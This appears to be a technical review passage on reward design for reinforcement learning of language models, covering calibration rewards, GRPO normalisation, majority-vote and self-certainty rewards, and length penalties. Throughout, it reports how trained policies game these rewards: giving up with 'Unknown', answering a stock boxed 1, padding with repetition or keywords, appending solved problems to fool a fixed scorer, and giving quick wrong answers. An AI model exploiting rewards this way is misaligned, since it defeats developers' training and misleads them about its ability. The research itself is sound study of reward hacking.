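On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty did almost no harm, and the log penalty lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when gaming appears to future work, but the accuracies they report may partly explain it. With correctness-only training, the model reached about 66% accuracy on each of these datasets, above both break-even points, and about 42% on each of the two where gaming appeared. A policy that gains from trying most questions may never learn to give up. This cannot be the full explanation, because the model answered only 32% of the hardest third of BigMath correctly and kept trying those problems under the doubled Brier penalty.

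Results from other models also show that the incentive to give up does not determine whether a model learns to do so. On the modified HotpotQA, Google's Gemma 4 E2B declined to answer 67% of the hard questions under the doubled Brier penalty but only 9% under the log penalty, even though the log penalty makes giving up more attractive. (Another language model judged which responses counted as declining.) Gemma trained for only 60 steps, compared with 500 for Qwen2.5-3B, so the log-trained model may not have had time to learn the exploit. Qwen3-4B gamed both schemes on the same dataset but neither on DeepMath. Frequent formatting failures make its DeepMath results hard to compare across rewards, but its 79% accuracy with the log penalty shows that it had not given up.

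Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which uses the safe combination of correctness minus a Brier penalty. They also proved that a version with a log penalty could favour wrong answers, and built a small task to demonstrate it. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the log penalty, it answered −1 almost every time and scored zero. It kept guessing when trained with the Brier penalty, and was right 34.4% of the time with a calibration error of 0.02.

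On HotpotQA, however, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR, and Damani and colleagues saw no evidence of gaming. They suggested that whether gaming appears depends on the data and the size of the model. Their test rules out a general collapse in accuracy, but it would not have shown whether the policy had learned to give up only when evidence was missing, because every test question came with both relevant paragraphs. In training, a third of the questions lacked one of these paragraphs and another third lacked both. On six other datasets, the log version averaged 53.6%, close to the 53.9% of correctness-only training, so any such habit probably had little effect there.

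RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 while losing 0.9 percentage points in accuracy. On mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss in accuracy. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar datasets, but the average error there was still large, at 0.21.

One variant produced what looked like deliberate errors. Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples of uncertainty analysis, then trained it with RLCR on mathematics. On other subjects, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but put a seemingly random number in the answer tags. It had no incentive from the reward to do this. Telling it in the prompt not to insert arbitrary numbers raised accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%, which suggests it had picked up a formatting habit from the mathematics problems.

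### Limiting the log penalty

The log score becomes usable if the developer limits how extreme a confidence can be and reduces the weight to match. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the policy output its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the scorer converted to a value between 1/202 and 201/202. The largest log penalty was therefore ln(202), or about 5.3. At full weight, a right answer with the lowest confidence would earn 1 − 5.3 = −4.3, while a wrong one would earn about 0. Dividing the log penalty by 5.3 (a weight of about 0.19) raises the right answer's reward to 0 and removes the incentive to give up.

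With this weight, accuracy matched correctness-only training on every dataset in the table. The full-weight log penalty used the same clipping limits and still drove accuracy on DeepMath to zero, so clipping alone would not have been enough. For limits of ε and 1 − ε, the weight can be at most 1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 0.22 when the limits are 1% and 99%.

A policy could also try to avoid the penalty by leaving out its confidence or writing something unreadable. Tan and colleagues blocked this by assigning any invalid entry the worst possible confidence for that answer.

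### Normalisation can undo the guarantee

The proof that RLCR is safe concerns average rewards, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes how much each group counts towards the average. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. In a group of eight rollouts, four are real attempts with an honest confidence of 0.1, and four say "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A failed attempt earns −0.01, a successful one earns 0.19, and "Unknown" earns 0. On average, an attempt earns 0.01 more than answering "Unknown".

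All four attempts fail about 66% of the time. The rewards then differ by only 0.01, but the division turns this into an advantage of −1 for each attempt and +1 for each "Unknown". When one attempt succeeds, the average advantage of the four attempts is only about +0.31. Across all outcomes, an attempt's average advantage is about −0.54, so the update trains the policy to answer "Unknown" even though attempting an answer gets a higher reward on average.

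Damani and colleagues removed this division because they thought that doing so might help the policy learn from extreme miscalibration, and Tan and colleagues also trained without it. Their results therefore do not show that RLCR is safe under standard GRPO. Judging by the arithmetic, it is probably unsafe on questions that the policy rarely gets right.

Even without the division, the safe reward gives little incentive to attempt hard questions. At a 10% chance of success, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.1 under a correctness-only reward but only 0.01 under RLCR. This may explain why Qwen3-4B, trained with RLCR's reward on the modified HotpotQA, still declined to answer 25% of the hard questions, down only slightly from 27% before training. Correctness-only training reduced the figure to 6%.

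### Rewards for abstaining

Declining to answer is sometimes reasonable. When both relevant sources are missing, many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is wrong four times in five. The doubled Brier penalty is a problem because it sets the threshold for declining at one half, which the developer may not have intended.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the threshold explicit. As Tan and colleagues describe the scheme, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold chosen in advance. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75, where the model should answer only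 if it is more than 75% sure.

A single threshold teaches the policy to judge whether its confidence is above or below that threshold, but little else. Damani and colleagues tested a version that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the t = 0.5 scheme on a different scale. When they told the model never to abstain, it answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but its calibration error was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR. They also warn that a policy that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them.

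Averaging over many thresholds brings back a reward for stated confidence. The developer can draw t at random after the policy states its confidence c, and count the answer only if c is at least t. If low thresholds are more likely, in proportion to 1 − t, the average reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove a more general result for schemes that satisfy the weaker form of their conditions, in which the reward must never fall as the answer improves but need not rise. Every such scheme is an average of this kind plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones.

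If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). This scheme also passes the test, yet Qwen2.5-3B trained with it reached only 26% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42% for correctness-only training. This may be because the scheme penalizes overconfidence heavily and the model began training with an average confidence above 90%. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. The conditions guarantee that a capable, honest policy would earn the most, but training may not produce one.

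### Confidence checked against agreement

A confidence reward can also be gamed when the scorer checks the stated confidence against something other than the correct answer. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025), the policy answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstention. A separate language model groups answers that mean the same thing. "Sure" earns 1 point if at least five of the ten answers share that meaning, and "unsure" earns 1 point if fewer do.

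The policy could collect this reward by giving the same wrong answer ten times and calling it "sure". To prevent this, An and Xu add a reward for answers that match the known solution. If the two rewards have equal weight, ten identical right answers earn 2 points each and ten identical wrong ones earn 1.

This extra reward discourages false confidence only on questions the policy sometimes answers correctly. If the policy never finds the right answer, ten different guesses marked "unsure" earn 1 point each, and so do ten copies of one wrong answer marked "sure". If "sure" earned the point only when the answer was correct, the unsure guesses would score higher.

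In tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the method achieved the best balance between answering and abstaining on all three datasets not used in training. But on the training dataset, it was worse than every other trained method at abstaining on questions the original model had got wrong. A drift towards confident agreement could cause this, but so could real learning, because the measure treats declining those questions as correct even if the model has since learned the answers. Llama's accuracy on that dataset did rise from 48.8% to 59.4%.

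## Rewards for the model's internal certainty and self-agreement

Scoring a model's stated confidence usually requires a correct answer to compare it with. Some developers train without correct answers, because expert labels are expensive or because nobody knows the answer yet. They compute the reward from the model's own outputs, measuring either how sharply its token probabilities concentrate or how often its answers to the same question agree. Both measures tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they can stand in for correctness. They usually replace the main reward instead of supplementing it.

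### Five formulas

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these rewards. At each position in a response of T tokens, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary of V tokens.

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | (1/T) × sum over positions and vocabulary of p(v) × ln p(v) | One next token is nearly certain at each position |
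| Mean log-probability | (1/T) × sum over positions of ln p(token written) | Each token written was a likely one |
| Sequence probability | Product over positions of p(token written) | The response as a whole was likely |
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) × sum over positions and vocabulary of ln(V × p(v)) | The probabilities are far from uniform |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common in the group, otherwise 0 | The rollouts agree |

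The entropy and self-certainty rewards both rise as probabilities become more concentrated, but the entropy reward has a maximum of 0, while self-certainty has no maximum. With a vocabulary of two tokens, moving from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01 raises the entropy reward from −0.33 to −0.06 and self-certainty from 0.51 to 1.61. The majority vote does not use probabilities and requires only a way to tell whether two answers match. Despite the name, the winning answer can have fewer than half the votes.

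If a developer instead added a majority-vote reward to a correctness reward, it would act like an ungated format bonus, which is given even when the answer is wrong. In groups where every answer is wrong, GRPO would reinforce the most common one.

### Early gains

Training on these rewards often works at first. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained this way on 7,500 competition problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on correct answers and training on majority voting both reached 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, although it was trained only on mathematics, while training on correct answers lowered the score to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues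 attribute the better transfer to self-certainty scoring the whole response instead of just its final answer.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families for low token entropy, a method they call RENT. They also trained each model on a format reward alone, to check whether the models were only learning to present answers properly. RENT scored higher in 25 of 30 comparisons. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, where accuracy rose from 11.0% to 27.0% with RENT and to 15.6% with the format reward. This model's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with RENT, and to 52.8% with either the format reward or random rewards. About a third of RENT's average gain may therefore have had little to do with certainty.

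For four of the five benchmarks, RENT trained models on the test questions without their answers. For the fifth, GSM8K, it used separate training problems. Five of the six models gained 1.1 percentage points or less on GSM8K, but they had started at 75% or higher and had less room to improve. The sixth, a Mistral model, gained 11 points.

### How voting sharpens a distribution

He and colleagues derive what majority voting does to the answers on a single problem. Each round of training looks for the policy that maximises

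average reward − β × (KL divergence from the current policy).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the cost of moving. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Since the vote pays 1 or 0, responses with the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β) and the rest by 1. If the majority answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

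p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β = 1 and the majority answer has a share of 0.40. Multiplying that share by e gives 1.087, so the new share is 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60), or about 0.64. If each later round also reaches its optimum, the share rises to 0.83 and then 0.93. The odds, p / (1 − p), grow by a factor of e each round, so the share approaches 1.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Over three rounds, accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority is right, but falls from 30% to 3.5% if the majority is wrong and 30% of the responses were right at the start.

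Real training takes only one gradient step per round, so it moves only part of the way. In their experiments, He and colleagues trained on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step to keep the vote steady. The majority answer's share rose from 7–15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. On all four problems, the answer that led at the start stayed in the lead.

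GRPO's usual penalty measures drift from the original model instead of the current policy, which should limit how far the sharpening can go. With β = 1, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. But He and colleagues set β to 0.005 when they tried such a penalty, which makes the multiplier e^200 and the limit indistinguishable from 1. The penalty delayed the eventual collapse by only about 40 steps.

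They extend the argument to the other rewards less rigorously. Log-probability and sequence probability directly favour responses that are already likely. Self-certainty pushes the policy towards concentrated distributions but does not directly favour likely responses, because an unlikely response can also pass through positions where the probabilities are concentrated.

The derivation alone implies that the model would settle on its original majority answer to each problem. Its accuracy would then match the original model's majority vote, which is normally better than a single response. In practice, long training runs end with accuracy far below that.

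### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems. On three held-out competitions, the model's accuracy at first matched or beat that of the same model trained on correct answers, then fell while the voting reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for all five rewards, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

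The model collapsed sooner when the vote included more rollouts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data. A larger group identifies the leading answer more reliably, but He and colleagues suggest that it also strengthens the push towards that answer.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Gradual decline:** Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
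- **Very short answers:** Sequence probability multiplies numbers below 1, so each extra token lowers it. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token response scores 0.60 and a 100-token response scores 0.006.
- **Repetition:** Low entropy and mean log-probability are averages over tokens, and repeated text is easy to predict. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 cuts the average to about 0.11.

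A policy can also earn the majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that answering 0 to every mathematics problem would earn full reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw nearly this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the DAPO problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers. It then collapsed, just as the voting reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1 and a few incoherent tokens. For example, one prompt asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The original model began a sensible derivation, which leads to 8, but the trained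 model wrote "espionage" and a boxed 1.

The sharpening formula cannot explain how a stock answer spreads across problems, because it treats each problem separately and assumes that the problem keeps its original majority answer. A stock answer can spread in training because all the problems update the same parameters.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Shared parameters also help to explain the early gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step sums the gradients from a batch of problems. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote on one problem therefore does little to worsen the model's output on it. Wrong votes matter mainly when many of them, across different problems, push the parameters in the same direction.

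If B gradients each have length s, and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ, their sum has length

s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)).

If 256 gradients are unrelated, ρ is 0 and their sum is 16 times as long as one gradient. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.022 for correct-answer gradients in Qwen3-4B-Base on problems where the majority was right, which makes the sum about 41 times as long. The errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as the gradients from random rewards, so they largely cancelled. On all five models tested, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within measurement error.

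Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the correct-answer rewards in two ways on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of them at random left the direction of the average update unchanged. When they instead took the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones, flipping 20% lowered the cosine similarity with the true update from 1 to 0.29, and flipping 31% lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Self-certainty, which favours a certain kind of response on every problem, had a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.997 for majority voting.

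This helps explain why performance can rise above the original model's majority vote. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 difficult held-out problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

The agreement holds for individual steps, but whole runs can still end in different places. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when training used voted answers, and to 84.5% when it used correct answers. Across nine steps, the voting errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The boxed 1 is probably the extreme case, where wrong votes on different problems reinforce the same stock answer once the policy starts to favour it, so a larger batch no longer cancels them.

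### Small problem sets and other repairs

Limiting the number of problems prevented the collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They also trained on 32 problems for which nearly every vote was wrong, and accuracy on two held-out competitions still improved.

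Shafayat and colleagues plausibly suggest that on a small set, the rollouts for each problem soon agree and earn equal rewards, so learning stops before the model starts giving a stock answer. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree, so learning continues. Voting is therefore safer for test-time training, in which a model practises on a small set of unlabelled test questions before answering them. RENT's four benchmarks of this kind had between 30 and 500 questions.

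Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse on larger problem sets. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with correct answers for just 1% of the problems. The other two kept only the easiest third of the problems, judged either by accuracy or, without any labels, by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. On these easier problems, the policy trained for three passes without collapsing, though it might have collapsed later.

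The remaining repair took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. This stabilised training and performed about as well as the changing vote did at its best. The policy can no longer earn the reward by switching to a stock answer, but it is still rewarded for repeating the original model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but pushed the policy much less strongly towards correct answers.

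Keeping the scorer fixed had the opposite effect for self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues computed certainty with the original model, the policy learned to game it after about 100 steps by appending another, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed, whereas training stayed stable in the same test when the scorer was updated along with the policy. The difference is probably that only one answer per problem matches a fixed label, while a fixed certainty scorer rates any text, so the policy can search for text that scores well.

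Another approach is to reward something harder to fake than agreement. Zhang and colleagues score whether the intermediate steps of a solution consistently point to its final answer, and add a bonus for less predictable reasoning. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct trained this way reached 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 51.8% from training on correct answers. But the score comes entirely from the model's own probabilities. In a study by He and colleagues, the model instead checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. The checks became less accurate around step 200 as the policy learned to exploit them, then recovered, while true performance kept rising. The base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, and the instruction-tuned version learned with both.

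### Differences between models and Model Collapse Step

Results from one model often fail to carry over to another. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, showed lasting improvement from majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, in contrast to Intuitor's results. Longer training may partly explain the difference.

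Results also depended on how the model was prepared before this training. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on worked reasoning before training it by majority vote, and it made modest gains. The gains were much larger when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. In experiments by He and colleagues, a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters had collapsed by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable. Larger models were not always more stable, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

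He and colleagues use these differences to test how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They train it by majority vote and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the correct answer. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 40% of responses, while 30% are right and 30% give other wrong answers. Only the last group is rewarded correctly, by getting no reward, so reward accuracy is 30%. It reaches zero when every response gives the same wrong answer.

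Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on correct answers. When a model collapsed predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the gap between the model's accuracy in one attempt and its success rate in 256. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, measuring this used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on correct answers.

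The evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests, because much of the correlation may come from the difference between two clusters of models. Under the fast settings, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. Reward accuracy, as He and colleagues define it, also can't be calculated without correct answers, so their description of the test as needing none applies only to the training.

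## Rewards for longer or shorter answers

Developers reward length in both directions. Reasoning models often solve more problems as their responses grow, which is a reason to pay for longer ones. But every token costs money and time, which is a reason to charge for it. If a response has L tokens, the simplest versions are

Bonus: R = C + L / L_max

Penalty: R = C − λL.

C is the reward for correctness, L_max is the most tokens a response may contain, and λ is the penalty per token. Length is a proxy for thorough reasoning in the first formula and for efficiency in the second.

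### Bonuses for longer reasoning

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the bonus in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, with C set to 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bonus lengthened responses more than any other method they tried, but it lowered accuracy because more responses hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

The formula gives the policy a reason to run to the length limit. If the scorer treats an unfinished response as wrong, that response earns −1 + 1 = 0, the most that any wrong response can earn. A response that finishes at half the limit with a 20% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.6 for correctness plus 0.5 for length, or −0.1 in total. Finishing at that length gives a higher average reward only if the chance of being right is above 25%.

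Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding "reasoning actions". They counted the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" in each response and added min(count, 20) / 20 to the reward. The cap of 20 was meant to keep the model from learning only to produce the keywords. Responses still grew longer, and this was the only variant without a clear loss of accuracy. The cap probably limits the damage from gaming more than it prevents gaming, because 20 keywords take up little of a response but earn the full bonus whether or not the model reconsiders anything. Chen and colleagues concluded that longer responses result from better reasoning and that developers should let them emerge from training.

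Answers can also grow too long without a bonus for length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded two models only for correct answers, and both models' reasoning grew until it exceeded the 16,000-token limit and accuracy collapsed. To control length, the researchers designed a "cosine reward", named after the shape of its curve. Short correct answers earn the most, followed by long correct answers, long wrong ones and short wrong ones. Long wrong answers earn more than short wrong ones to encourage the model to reason longer on problems it is failing.

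The cosine reward made training steadier and improved accuracy. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. If the model never gets a question right, only length changes its reward, and repetition is an easy way to add length. Yeo and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising repeated sequences of tokens. This worked better when they applied the penalty to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response. They also found that length grew explosively if longer right answers earned more than shorter ones.

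A more limited bonus can help. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), only wrong answers lose reward for being shorter than a target, which is set slightly above the initial model's usual length for that problem. The largest penalties are small, at 0.3 for a shortfall of 9,000 tokens. A second penalty applies when a response repeats the same ten-token phrase more than ten times. Together, these terms raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 53.8%.

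This model's responses were fairly short at the start and could usefully get longer, which may partly explain why the bonus helped here and hurt in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Without the repetition penalty, the model padded its reasoning, and when the target was 8,000 tokens above its usual length, it fell into repetitive loops. Wang, Yan and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of different phrases directly, but the model produced random characters and irrelevant typesetting symbols, and its accuracy dropped.

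### When a quick wrong answer pays

A penalty on every token can raise the reward for shorter answers even when they are less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average response of Llama-3.2-1B to GSM8K problems had fallen from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward on these test problems still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the reduction in the token penalty was larger than the loss in accuracy.

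At that penalty per token, suppose the policy can either spend 90 tokens on an attempt with a 30% chance of success or write a wrong answer in 10 tokens. The attempt's average reward is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, while the wrong answer's reward is −0.05. The extra 80 tokens reduce the reward by 0.40, so the attempt is better on average only if its chance of success is above 40%. As with the unsafe confidence rewards, the policy gets more reward by giving up on the harder problems.

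Penalties that compare the lengths of answers within a group can create the same incentive. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes the length term used for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model. The term ranges from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest, but is capped at 0 for wrong answers. If correctness is worth 1 and the length term has full weight, the shortest response earns 0 if wrong, while the longest earns 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. The longest response therefore has a higher expected reward than the shortest wrong answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

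The obvious repair is to apply the length term only to right answers, but this too can go wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a term designed by other researchers:

S = −α × σ((L − mean length) / standard deviation of length).

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers in the group, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At first, training accuracy fell while total reward rose. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model collecting the brevity reward with overly short responses, particularly on simpler questions. With α = 0.2, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.1% on MATH-500, but only from 28.9% to 28.1% on the much harder AIME 2024.

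Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the rise in total reward. The formula compares the lengths of right answers with one another, so their average length term stays near −α/2 however short they all become. Some of the rise may have come from fewer badly formatted responses, which earned −1, compared with −0.5 for other wrong answers. The formula still rewards each right answer for being shorter than the others, so the pressure to shorten continues as long as their lengths differ.

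### Comparing answers on length and correctness together

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a simpler penalty, in which a right answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right and have an average length of L̄. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives a right answer of length L an advantage of

(1 − n/G) − γ × (L − (n/G) × L̄).

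Wrong answers have no length term but still count in the average, so the formula compares L with a number smaller than L̄, the average length of a right answer, which would be the fair comparison. If two of eight answers are right and average 5,000 tokens, the formula compares L with only 1,250 tokens. A right answer of 5,000 tokens then counts as 3,750 tokens too long, and with γ = 0.0001 its advantage drops from 0.75 to 0.375. If all eight answers are right and average 5,000 tokens, a 5,000-token answer loses nothing. Peng and colleagues conclude that the penalty falls too heavily on right answers to hard problems.

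That calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which undoes much of the effect. If both right answers have 5,000 tokens, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and six zeros, and each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as with no penalty. The division causes more trouble on easy problems. If all eight answers are right but differ in length, it enlarges the differences in reward however small γ is, as it did for format when every answer was wrong, and the policy learns only about length from that problem.

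The experiments fit this second account better. When Peng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using GRPO with the penalty, its average response on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, the hardest, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%. Training on correctness alone, with a closely related algorithm, reached 85.1% on GSM8K and 25.0% on AIME 2025, so the penalty lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points on the easy problems and less than two on the hard ones.

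Hard problems still carry a separate risk, because a right answer longer than 1/γ tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong one. With γ = 0.0001, the limit is 10,000 tokens, and the original model's answers averaged 12,158 tokens on AIME 2025.

Peng and colleagues' fix calculates two advantages. The first compares all the answers on correctness. The second compares only the correct answers on length and is multiplied by the share of answers that are correct, so length counts for less on hard problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model trained this way reached 68.5% accuracy with 4,908 tokens. Correctness-only training gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and the simple penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747 tokens.

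They also removed each part of the repair in turn. Without the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. Without the separate comparison, accuracy fell only to 25.4%, but responses grew from 9,616 to 11,111 tokens. In this test, the adjustment for difficulty protected accuracy most, and the separate comparison mainly saved tokens. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

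### Targets and budgets

A developer can also set a length target, so that shortening a response below the target earns no extra reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared several such rules on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaging the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Rule during training | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.9 | 28.9 | 10,177 |
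| Cut responses off at 8,192 tokens | 55.3 | 24.8 | 2,915 |
| Cut responses off at 4,096 tokens | 49.4 | 19.2 | 1,646 |
| Reward right answers for being shorter than others (α = 0.2) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 3,085 |
| State a budget in the prompt (L1-Max-4096) | 51.4 | 20.0 | 1,245 |
| Add 0.5 for right answers within 8,192 tokens (LASER) | 60.2 | 31.5 | 4,509 |
| Same bonus, with targets that depend on difficulty (LASER-D) | 60.3 | 34.2 | 3,520 |

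The simplest rule is to cut responses off at a length limit, but this treats a long correct answer as wrong. At the start of training, an 8,192-token limit cut off more than 45% of responses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' method, LASER, lets long answers finish and only withholds the length bonus.

LASER-D sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of the eight rollouts are correct. It regularly tests the policy on a small sample of problems and, for each difficulty level, picks the shortest target length that should yield at least one complete, correct answer per group. The calculation assumes that at least six of the eight answers to an easy problem are correct, so the target only has to fit a sixth of the responses. For a hard problem, it assumes only one is correct, so the target has to fit all of them. The target for hard problems stayed near the maximum, which left almost no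 pressure to shorten those answers. The testing added 3.5% to the computation.

The table probably overstates how much the bonuses improve reasoning, because it includes no model trained on correctness alone. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, such training raised the same starting model's average accuracy by about three points. The advantage over the other length rules is better supported, and it also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of LASER-D used 38% fewer tokens but lost about one point of accuracy.

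Adjusting for difficulty also has some independent support. In experiments on Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the right answers. The finding also suggests a limit, since allowing longer answers on the hardest problems may mostly add tokens that don't help.

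The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, warns that a policy can fill its length budget with repetition if the reward is highest at an exact length. It recommends penalising only length over the budget and rewarding brevity only when the output is good.

Another option is to penalise some reasoning steps more than others. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalising total length shortened responses by more than 56% but lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 3.9%. Dividing the penalty equally or unevenly among the steps gave the same average accuracy, 53.4%, but the uneven division used 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

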